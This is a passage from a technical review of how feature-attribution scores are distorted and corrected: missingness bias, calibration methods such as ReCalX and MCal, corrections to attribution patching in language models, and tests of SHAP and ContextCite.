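| Score | a | b | c | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
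| Drop from masking alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| The same, corrected | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.17 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.67 |
| The same, corrected | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The correction changes the Shapley values and their ratios but can't change their order in this model, because a raises the output more than b does whatever other features are present. If one feature mattered more than another in some combinations and less in others, the correction could also reverse the order of their Shapley values.

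### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a network's predictions caused by the values that stand in for missing inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a vision transformer that looks for tumors in brain scans. It correctly labels one scan "tumor" when it receives the complete image, and also when it receives only some of the relevant regions. Blacking out irrelevant regions instead changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. A masking method would therefore credit those irrelevant regions with the diagnosis. Across many scans, masking shifts the labels towards "healthy", even when the masks avoid the central areas where tumors are most likely.

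The usual measure, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares how often the network predicts each class with and without masking:

missingness bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on clean inputs)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ P(k) · ln(P(k) / Q(k))

The bias that masking introduces can be measured as the KL divergence of the network's label frequencies on masked inputs from those on clean inputs. It is zero when the frequencies are identical. If the network labels 60 percent of clean scans "tumor" but only 30 percent of masked ones, and labels the rest "no tumor", the bias is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18.

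Missingness bias differs from miscalibration because it depends only on the predicted labels. It is zero if masking changes as many labels from "tumor" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumor", however many of them are wrong. It can also be above zero for a perfectly calibrated network. Suppose 60 percent of patients have a tumor and the mask covers the whole scan. The best possible prediction is then a 60 percent probability of a tumor for every patient, so every scan gets the label "tumor" and the missingness bias is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51.

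Older remedies fill the masked parts of the input with more realistic content, retrain the network on masked inputs, or redesign it so that it can skip missing patches. Sridhar and colleagues object that these take a lot of work, and that users can't retrain or redesign a model they can access only through an online interface. Correcting the model's outputs takes much less work.

### Calibrating on clean images only

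Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, calibrated several image classifiers and compared their heatmaps before and after. One of their two techniques was temperature scaling, which divides the network's logits (its class scores before the softmax) by a single number T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class has the highest probability.

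Scafarto and colleagues found that temperature scaling made heatmaps from two masking methods, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, smoother and improved their results on the deletion test. Heatmaps from gradient methods changed little. The researchers scaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, so their experiments don't show how temperature scaling affects the size of the scores. They fitted the temperatures to clean images, although masking methods mostly use the model's outputs on masked images.

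### How calibration error distorts importance

Decker and colleagues worked out what poor calibration under masking does to a measure of global importance. They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the reduction in the network's average loss when it sees S instead of a fully masked input. The loss is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Predictive power then splits into three parts:

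predictive power of S = baseline bias + information − calibration error

- **Baseline bias** is KL(P(Y) ‖ f(fully masked input)), where P(Y) stands for the true class frequencies. It is zero if the network outputs those frequencies when it sees nothing.
- **Information** is the mutual information between the label and the network's output on S, meaning how much the output reduces uncertainty about the label.
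- **Calibration error** is the average KL divergence from the true class frequencies, among inputs with the same output, to the probabilities in that output.

The split follows because a classifier's average loss equals the uncertainty about the label, minus the information in the output, plus the calibration error. A fully masked input that is always the same carries no information about the label, so its average loss is the uncertainty plus the baseline bias. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the uncertainty. The first term has this simple form only if all fully masked inputs are identical, as they are with black pixels but not with blurring.

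Suppose two classes are equally common and a set S of features lets the network sort inputs into two equal groups, one with 80 percent dogs and the other with 20 percent. The information is 0.19. If the network outputs "dog" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for these groups, its calibration error is 0.14. With zero baseline bias, the predictive power is then only 0.05, so overconfidence has removed most of the features' value. If the network also outputs a 0.8 probability of "dog" for a fully masked image, the baseline bias adds 0.22. This raises the predictive power to 0.28, which is more than the 0.19 of information in the output.

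Baseline bias affects the size of scores more than their ranking. When Shapley values divide predictive power among d features, the bias enters once, when the first feature is added. Each feature comes first in 1/d of the orderings, so each score includes an extra bias/d. This leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the ratios between scores wrong.

When a network is perfectly calibrated under every mask, both error terms are zero and predictive power equals information. Decker and colleagues propose a correction, ReCalX, that is meant to bring a network close to this level of calibration.

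### One temperature for each level of masking

ReCalX fits several temperatures instead of one:

1. Divide the share of masked features, from 0 to 100 percent, into ten equal ranges.
2. For each range, take labelled validation inputs and mask random features so that the masked share falls in that range.
3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average loss on these masked inputs, judged by the true labels.
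4. When computing an explanation, check how much of each input is masked and divide the logits by the matching temperature.

The main experiments used 200 validation inputs with ten random masks each, which gave 2,000 examples per range. A few hundred inputs gave most of the benefit, and using more than ten ranges added little. Each explanation typically takes only milliseconds longer.

The table gives the highest calibration error across all levels of masking, measured on at least 5,000 fresh inputs. "One temperature" means ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to clean inputs. The MLP is a plain feed-forward network.

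| Network | Replacement | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Blur | 0.416 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| MLP, electricity data | Mean | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.016 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | Mean | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

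With two classes, a predicted probability of 0.975 gives an error of roughly 0.26 when the true frequency is 0.80. A prediction of 0.85 gives an error of 0.009 at the same true frequency. ReCalX therefore removes nearly all of a large error for the vision transformer when inputs are masked with zeros.

Ordinary temperature scaling made the vision transformer's calibration worse. This can happen when a network is underconfident on clean images but overconfident on masked ones, because a temperature below 1 reduces the underconfidence but increases the overconfidence. No single temperature would suit every level of masking. In most of the networks, the error grew with the share of the image masked, but for ResNet50 it was worst when little was masked. Replacing the masked parts with a blur instead of zeros helped the vision transformer a great deal but ResNet50 hardly at all, so using a gentler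 replacement isn't a reliable fix.

ReCalX was less effective on the credit data. It nearly halved the tabular ResNet's average error, from 0.072 to 0.037, but reduced the maximum error by only 7 percent.

### The bound for a single explanation

These results concern groups of inputs, while most users want to explain one prediction. Decker and colleagues offer a theorem for that case. Let φ be the scores for an input, and φ* the scores it would have if the network were perfectly calibrated under every mask. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

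(1/d) · Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 · ln(1/δ))

where CE_max is the largest calibration error under any mask.

As printed, this bound is too loose to be useful. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is 4.9. But a Shapley value computed from probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so two scores for the same feature differ by at most 2. Their average squared gap can't exceed 4, so the theorem rules nothing out at that confidence. The second term drops below 4 only when the confidence is under 86.5 percent, and is still 2.4 at 50 percent. Better calibration can't reduce the second term, because it doesn't include the calibration error. Applying ReCalX would lower the vision transformer's bound from 5.4 to 4.9.

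A more useful limit holds for the average input. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between a stated probability and the true frequency is at most half the KL divergence. Its average under any mask is therefore at most CE_max / 2. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, and (u − v)² is never more than 2u² + 2v². Together these give

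average over inputs of (1/d) · Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2 · CE_max

If the vision transformer's figures held for every mask, this limit would fall from 0.52 without correction to 0.016 with ReCalX. In the units of the scores, the typical gap per feature would be at most 0.72 without correction and 0.12 with ReCalX. Because the limit applies to the average, at most 5 percent of inputs can have a squared gap above 20 times the limit, or 0.31 with ReCalX. This is a weak guarantee for a single explanation, but it rules out some gaps, which the printed guarantee does not.

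However, the measured errors aren't the ones that either limit requires, because Decker and colleagues report the maximum over levels of masking, and each level pools many different masks. A network may be overconfident when the centre of the image is hidden and underconfident when the edges are. Pooling these cases can make the network look calibrated, and a single temperature can't correct both errors. The true CE_max could be much higher than 0.008.

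### MCal

Temperature scaling can't correct the label in the brain-scan example. Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which class ranks highest, so a scan the model labels "healthy" keeps that label. For the same reason, neither ordinary temperature scaling nor ReCalX can change the missingness bias, which depends only on the predicted labels.

MCal, the method that Sridhar and colleagues propose, uses a more flexible correction. It takes the logits z and computes new ones by an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by an addition:

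R(z) = Wz + b

For a network with m classes, the matrix W has m² entries and the vector b has m, for a total of 20 parameters with the four classes in the brain-scan data. MCal can, for example, lower the logit for "healthy" by a fixed amount, or lower it only when another logit is high. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each fraction of the input that is masked.

Fitting requires pairs of clean and masked inputs. The network labels the clean input, and training adjusts W and b so that the corrected output on the masked input gives that label a high probability. With r = Wz + b and y the label from the clean input, the loss for one pair is

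loss = ln(Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)) − r_y

The first term is convex in r and the second is linear in r. Since r is linear in W and b, the total is convex in W and b. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution, wherever it starts. In one set of experiments, fitting took no more than five seconds.

Convexity guarantees the best fit to the fitting data, but that fit may be poor on new inputs. For 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, and a map that large can reproduce a small set of examples perfectly without generalising. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large values or letting each new logit depend only on the corresponding old one.

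Researchers tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for scans and tissue images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions, and decision trees for tabular data. On one of the tabular datasets, MCal reduced the missingness bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while retraining reduced it to about 0.006. MCal also beat temperature scaling, which was inevitable because temperature scaling can't change the predicted label.

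MCal's advantage over retraining is less clear. Retraining did best on the brain scans, where it cut the bias to 0.0007. MCal also had a separate map for each level of masking, whereas the retrained network had to handle every level with one set of weights. With a single map for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Still, the results show that much of the bias can be removed without changing the network's internal workings. Sridhar and colleagues call the bias "superficial" in that sense, but acknowledge that it may be harder to correct in other kinds of model.

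### True labels or the network's own predictions

ReCalX fits its correction to the true labels, whereas MCal fits its correction to the network's predictions on the complete inputs. Suppose a network gives the same output for a group of masked scans. If 75 percent of these patients have a tumor, but the network would label 90 percent of the complete scans "tumor", ReCalX is fitted to move the probability towards 0.75, and MCal towards 0.90.

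| | ReCalX | MCal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | True label | Network's label for the clean input |
| Correction | One number per level of masking | A matrix and a vector per level of masking |
| Can change the predicted class | No | Yes |
| Needs labelled data | Yes | No |
| Meaning of a corrected 0.8, if the fit is good | 80 percent of such cases belong to the class | The network would give 80 percent of such cases this label if it saw the whole input |

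The difference matters most when the network makes mistakes. If it labels a healthy scan "tumor", a doctor may want to know what led to the error. With MCal's target, the scores explain the network's own decision. ReCalX's target also accounts for how often similar outputs are correct, so its scores partly describe how trustworthy the network's evidence is.

ReCalX's target helps readers who want to interpret attribution scores as amounts. Suppose masking a dog's head lowers the corrected probability of "dog" from 0.8 to 0.5. Then 80 percent of images with the first output are dogs, as are 50 percent of images masked to the same degree with the second output. The drop of 0.3 is therefore a difference between two observable frequencies, whereas uncorrected outputs may not match such frequencies.

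Under MCal, the drop can be interpreted similarly, but in terms of the network's labels. However, MCal keeps only the network's label for the clean input and discards its confidence, so a scan that the network barely classifies as "tumor" has the same target as one it classifies confidently.

### Explaining a corrected model

Both methods explain a network with a correction step added, so a critic can object that they don't explain the original network. Decker and colleagues anticipate this objection by requiring the correction to be "information-preserving", which means that for every set of visible features, the corrected output must contain as much information about the label as the original output. Temperature scaling meets this condition because anyone who knows the temperature can recover the original probabilities from the corrected ones.

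This condition alone would allow a correction that swaps the probabilities of "tumor" and "healthy", because the swap is reversible and preserves all the information, even though it would reverse every diagnosis. Decker and colleagues also impose a stricter requirement that rules out the swap: a higher probability must stay higher after correction. MCal doesn't have to satisfy either condition, since its matrix may merge distinct outputs and its purpose is to change labels.

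Preserving information separately for each set of features also doesn't preserve the differences between sets, which attribution scores consist of. A correction that varies with the level of masking can give a score to a feature that the network ignores. For example, if the toy model had another feature e with no effect on f, masking e would leave f at 0.8. But the correction halves the log-odds of every masked input, so the output would become 0.67 and e would get a score of 0.13. Halving was right on average for inputs with a missing feature, but this input needed no correction.

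In an image with hundreds of patches, masking one patch rarely moves the input into another of ReCalX's ten ranges, so this problem mostly doesn't affect scores from single-feature masking. It does affect LIME and Shapley values, which combine outputs from every masking level. The effect should be similar for all features, so it may not change their order much, but it can distort the ratios between their scores. One can check for it by scoring a feature known to have no influence.

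Whether a correction is appropriate depends on how the network will be used. If a hospital deploys the network together with its correction, the corrected version is the right one to explain. Sridhar and colleagues have this use in mind, and report that MCal improves accuracy at every level of masking as well as on clean inputs. If the hospital deploys the original network and some scans arrive with parts missing, the network's tendency to label them "healthy" is a dangerous fault, and correcting the outputs before explaining them would hide it from an auditor. Only the uncorrected output shows how the original network responds to a masked input, even if that output looks odd.

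### Better order, but untested size

The experiments on explanation quality mostly test the order of the scores. Decker and colleagues used remove-and-retrain, a ranking test, on networks for tabular data. On the electricity data, removing the three features that ranked highest with ReCalX raised the retrained network's loss by 33 percent, compared with 24 percent for the top three without ReCalX. Results on the other datasets were in the same direction. ReCalX seems to help find the features most informative about the label.

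*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, compared heatmaps with the parts of an image that people consider important. ReCalX raised the rank correlation for Shapley values from 0.16 to 0.24 with one network and from 0.20 to 0.22 with another. The share of the positive score inside a box around the object also rose, for example from 36 to 38 percent. That share depends on the relative size of the scores but not on their overall scale. As with the bird annotations used to test CALM, agreement with people doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful to the network.

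ReCalX also made the scores more stable when the input changed very slightly. For LIME on the vision transformer, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16 on the measure that Decker and colleagues used. Like stability between runs, this kind of stability doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the network.

Sridhar and colleagues evaluated MCal on the brain scans using sufficiency, the drop in the predicted class's probability when only the k top-ranked features remain. Lower is better, and MCal lowered it for both LIME and SHAP. This improvement may not come entirely from better explanations, because MCal is trained to reproduce the clean prediction on masked inputs and should reduce the drop for almost any selection of features, including a bad one. Applying the same test to randomly ranked features on the corrected network would show how much of the gain comes from better explanations.

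They also report a smaller drop when the k top-ranked features are removed, and count this as robustness. In the deletion test, the same result would count against the corrected explanations, because a larger drop is better.

None of these experiments compares the size of a score with a measured effect. Such a comparison needs a reference effect that does not depend on the correction. If both the score and the effect come from masking one feature in the same corrected network, they agree by construction, even if the correction is bad. Synthetic data would avoid this. When the formulas behind the data are known, a tester can calculate the label's true probability given any set of visible features, and so the true change when one of them is hidden. The tester could then fit a line to these changes, once against the original scores and once against the corrected ones, to see whether the correction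 brings the slope closer to 1.

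## Checking and correcting scores in language models

Attribution methods can also score the internal components of a language model, and the size of these scores is easier to check than for pixels or words. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP neurons, which process each position separately. Each component outputs an activation, which is a number or a list of numbers. Running the model on a different prompt supplies a replacement activation that the component really produces, so researchers don't have to invent a stand-in like a grey square.

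Consider the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. To find out how much one attention head contributes, they run the model on a second prompt with the names swapped and save the head's activation. They then rerun the original prompt with the saved activation in place of the head's own, and record how the output changes. This is activation patching. If a is the original activation, a + δ the replacement and M the output (such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John"), then

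activation-patching effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Each component needs a separate run, which is slow for a model with thousands of heads or neurons. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

attribution-patching score: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This method takes one forward pass for each prompt and a single backward pass. It is like gradient × input, but uses the difference between two activations in place of the input.

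Δ̂ and Δ describe the same intervention in the same units, so any gap between them is an error in Δ̂. A Shapley value and a masking drop, by contrast, can differ even when both are correct. Researchers still have to choose the second prompt and the output, and the new activation may never occur alongside the others in a normal run. These choices affect Δ̂ and Δ alike, so they don't complicate the comparison.

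A Taylor expansion describes the error:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast H changes between a and a + δ.

Gradient × input understated the effect of the function 1 − e^(−5x) because it used the slope at x = 1. Attribution patching from x = 0 to x = 1 would overstate it, since the slope at x = 0 is 5. The estimated rise would be 5, while the true rise is 0.993.

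### An early test with a slope of 0.531

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made an early comparison of attribution patching with activation patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They scored the connections between components, called edges, in a small model that completes Python documentation. The scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the activation-patching effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look twice as important as they are.

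This interpretation depends on which variable is on which axis. The paper describes plotting attribution scores "against" activation-patching effects, which would normally put the scores on the vertical axis. A slope of 0.531 would then suggest that the scores are too small. The paper's interpretation requires the scores to be on the horizontal axis. Its discussion fits that arrangement, since it describes the rightmost point as an edge whose effect attribution patching overestimates.

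Even with the axes that way round, the slope doesn't show that every score is twice its effect. If every score were double its effect, the scores would have twice the standard deviation of the effects. The correlation is √0.27, or 0.52, and dividing the slope by it gives the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.531 / 0.52 = 1.02, so the spreads are almost equal whichever variable is on the horizontal axis.

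| | If every score were twice its effect | Values implied by the 2023 result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 0.52 |
| Spread of effects divided by spread of scores | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| Slope when predicting effects from scores | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Slope when predicting scores from effects | 2 | 0.51 |
| Error left after fitting the best line, as a share of the effects' spread | 0 | 0.85 |

Both slopes in the last column are about one half because the points are widely scattered. This doesn't mean that the scores are twice too large, since by the same reasoning the effects would also be twice too large compared with the scores, and both can't be true.

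Roughly halving the scores and adding a suitable constant would bring the slope to 1 and make the scores right on average, but most of the error in individual scores would remain. The typical error would fall from about 0.97 to 0.85 standard deviations of the effects, ignoring any difference between the average score and the average effect. Predicting the average effect for every edge, without using the scores, would give an error of 1 standard deviation.

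Some edges had inflated scores. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved an outlying edge's activation from its original value to its replacement, the output rose steeply and then levelled off, like the curve 1 − e^(−5x). The initial slope therefore overstated the total change.

The scores nevertheless ranked edges well. Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest absolute scores and compared them with known circuits, the sets of edges that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for each task. Attribution patching recovered these circuits better than the leading automated method on two of three tasks, even though that method relies on activation patching. A researcher who saw only this ranking test would have had no reason to suspect an R² of 0.27.

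### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the new activation, not from the component itself. Correcting an MLP neuron's score using only the curvature of its activation function misses the curvature of the later layers that its output passes through. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Corrections based on the activation function alone left errors of more than 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

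Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term for the whole network:

corrected score = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

A Hessian for thousands of numbers would be enormous, but the formula only needs its product with δ. A computer can get this product by calculating the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result. The correction therefore takes two backward passes instead of one.

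Adding the second-order term can make a score less accurate if the activation moves too far. For 1 − e^(−5x), it changes the estimate from 5 to 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, so even the sign is wrong. To handle such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the move into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps, the estimate for this function is 0.79, and with ten it is 0.95, close to the true value of 0.993. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K², so doubling the number of steps should cut the error to about a quarter.

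The table shows some of their results. The error is the average absolute error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of all effects. In factual completion, the model finishes a statement of fact, and the second prompt has a random word in one position.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
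| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction removed most of the error on IOI for GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it slightly below the original value. On factual completion, the scores remained far from the measured effects even with five steps. Integrated gradients also had an error of 40.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B when Zhang and Wang applied it with ten steps to one head at a time. With enough steps, that calculation must converge to the exact effect, so the error may come from an abrupt change in the output along the integration path, or from some other difference between the calculation and the activation-patching measurement.

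The same second-order term also gives a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A high reliability score, despite the name, means that the attribution score is unreliable, because the missing second-order term is large compared with the attribution score. In the example of 1 − e^(−5x), the reliability score is 12.5 / 5 = 2.5. On Pythia-410M, reliability scores above 0.3 identified 89 percent of the attribution scores that were off by more than half, but 64 percent of the flagged components had smaller errors. The reliability score is therefore more useful for choosing which attribution scores to check than for deciding which to discard.

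For one attention head in GPT-2, attribution patching estimated less than a quarter of the true effect and ranked the head 27th, when its true rank was 7th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Underestimates like this one are further evidence against dividing every score by two.

### Learning corrections from exact measurements

Another way to correct the scores is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to adjust the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call their version of this GUIDED-AP. For a single prompt, it works on one layer at a time:

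1. Compute the attribution-patching score of every component.
2. Sort the components by the absolute value of their scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
3. Draw 64 components at random, eight from each group, and measure their effects by activation patching.
4. Subtract each score from the measured effect and take the median of these 64 errors.
5. Measure another 192 components, choosing those with the largest absolute scores.
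6. Report the exact effect for the 256 measured components, and the score plus the median error for all the others.

The method relies on many errors having the same sign. Suppose five errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.05 and −0.40. Their median is −0.03, and shifting all five scores by this amount lowers the total absolute error from 0.53 to 0.40. The mean is −0.106 because of the one large error, and shifting by that amount would raise the total to 0.59. The separate measurements in step 5 are meant to catch large errors.

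Adding the same amount to every unmeasured score corrects the intercept of the fitted line but doesn't change the slope or the scatter among those scores. It would have done little to reduce the scatter that Syed and colleagues found.

Measuring 64 typical components means measuring fewer of those with large scores. Zhang and colleagues show that, compared with using the same number of measurements only on the largest scores,

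reduction in total error = gain from the best possible shift − loss from estimating that shift − loss from checking fewer large scores

The correction can therefore do harm if the errors have mixed signs or vary widely. The 64 components also have to be representative. Correcting with the median from the components with the largest scores made the results worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

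GUIDED-AP was tested on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 of them per layer. With the same running time, its mean absolute error was lower than that of measuring only the neurons with the largest scores, by 17 percent on IOI, 20 percent on subject–verb agreement and 26 percent on factual completion. The reductions were 11 to 24 percent on a model with 14 billion parameters and 14 to 18 percent on one with 32 billion.

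The error was already small before correction. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, the errors of uncorrected attribution patching added up to 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the total absolute effect, and GUIDED-AP reduced this to 0.7 to 1.2 percent. The much larger errors in the previous table are for the five components with the largest effects, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Whether the correction saves time depends on the accuracy required. On IOI, GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to get the error below 1 percent, while measuring the largest scores took 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, measuring 32 neurons reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, faster than GUIDED-AP. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2 percent.

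Another version of GUIDED-AP estimates each component's average effect over many prompts. It makes 1,600 exact measurements on earlier prompts for the same task, averages the errors for each component, and adds that average to the component's later scores. This can correct a slope or reduce scatter, because each component gets its own adjustment. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of two Qwen models.

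| Use of GUIDED-AP | Compared with | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts, Gemma-2-9B | Measuring the largest scores for the same time | 17 to 26 percent lower |
| Average effects, factual completion, both Qwen models | Uncorrected averages | 75 to 79 percent lower |
| Average effects, subject–verb agreement, both Qwen models | Uncorrected averages | No clear improvement |
| Average effects, IOI, Qwen2.5 | Uncorrected averages | 52 percent higher |

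The 75 to 79 percent reduction is relative to uncorrected scores, so it doesn't show that the correction works better on averages than on single prompts. On factual completion, the errors of the averages recur from prompt to prompt, so measuring them once helps with later prompts. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the time spent on it. For shorter analyses, measuring the largest scores exactly is a better use of the time.

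The failure on IOI probably comes from how the method chooses which heads to measure. On each earlier prompt, it measures the heads with the largest scores, so it measures a given head mainly on prompts where that head's score is unusually large. Suppose the head's average error is −0.02 over all prompts but −0.10 on the prompts where it was measured. Correcting for an error of −0.10 then increases the size of the average error from 0.02 to 0.08. In general, a correction reduces the average error only if it has the same sign as that error and is less than twice its size. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias, but it would use more measurements on heads with little effect.

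### Differences between models

Good agreement between attribution patching and activation patching in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares the two methods in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. The researchers altered the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then patched the outputs of attention layers in the part of each model that generates movements.

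| Model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

In π0.5, attribution patching underestimated the effects of most layers. When the directions in the instruction were reversed, the scores for four layers were just above zero, at 0.0002 to 0.0013, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation to 0.25, but the ordinary correlation stayed at about 0.10. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the nonlinear effects of many later layers accumulate, which fits Zhang and Wang's explanation.

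A correlation can be high even when the scale is wrong, so the correlation of 0.946 for GR00T doesn't establish that attribution patching gets the magnitude of the effects right, although Wulff and Cangelosi take it as evidence that it does. A fitted slope and intercept would show whether the magnitudes are right. For π0.5, the correlation is low enough to rule out calibration at the level of individual layers, whatever the slope.

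Researchers using attribution patching on a new model should first measure a sample of effects in that model. A correction factor from another model could make the scores less accurate, since they may be too large in one model and too small in the other.

### SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for more interpretable units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might be active mainly in enthusiastic reviews. Researchers can switch it off or turn it up, convert the result back into ordinary activations, and run the rest of the language model on them.

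In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP scores predict the effects of these interventions. They used GPT-2 Small and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether a film review is positive, and computed SHAP scores for it. They then changed 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much each change shifted the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

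| Probe | Rank correlation of absolute scores with absolute effects | Rank correlation of signed scores with signed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The correlations for absolute values were weak but statistically significant. The correlations for signed values were not significant, so the scores did not reliably indicate whether raising a feature would make GPT-2 favour "wonderful" or "awful". For the neural-network probe, the rank correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. This agreement was therefore not evidence that any of the methods predicted the effects well.

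The SHAP scores describe the probe, while the interventions act on GPT-2, so these results don't show that SHAP explains the probe badly. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review even if the later layers of GPT-2 make little use of it. The experiment does show that reading a probe's SHAP scores as causal effects in the language model is a mistake. Attribution patching would be a more natural source of scores here because it works on the same features and logit difference.

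Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP tended to give higher absolute scores to features whose activation had changed than to others (AUROC 0.79). When they removed the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. All these measures use only the order of the scores, so the size of SHAP scores for such features remains untested.

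### Parts of a prompt

When a language model answers a question about a long document, users may want to know which sentences led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, address this with a method similar to LIME. The method removes a random half of the sentences, on average, and calculates the probability that the model would still give its original answer. It repeats this for different random selections, converts the probabilities to log-odds, and fits a linear model:

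log-odds of the original answer ≈ constant + Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score. If the linear model were exact, removing the sentence would lower the log-odds by wᵢ, whichever other sentences were present.

Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to Σ|wᵢ| and sets many weights to zero. ContextCite can therefore fit more weights than there are runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

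The penalty also shrinks the scores by pulling every weight towards zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which follows the ContextCite procedure, sets the penalty strength to 0.01 in a standard software library. With many runs and each sentence present half the time, this would reduce a weight by about 0.04 log-odds and set any smaller weight to zero. This bias is negligible for a sentence with an effect of 2 but not for one with an effect of 0.1.

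With few runs, the fit is less predictable. *Tokengeist* (2026) used 64 runs for conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and notes that the data can't determine all the weights and that only a few are nonzero. A sentence with a score of zero may therefore have had an effect that the fit missed or attributed to another sentence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores with two main measures. One is a ranking test that removes the highest-scoring sentences. The other, the linear datamodeling score, keeps random selections of sentences and computes the rank correlation between the sum of their scores and the actual probability of the answer. This measure uses the values of the scores, not just their order, since doubling one score could change the order of the sums. Doubling all the scores would not change the result, so *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*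 (2026) describes it as a test of relative effects.

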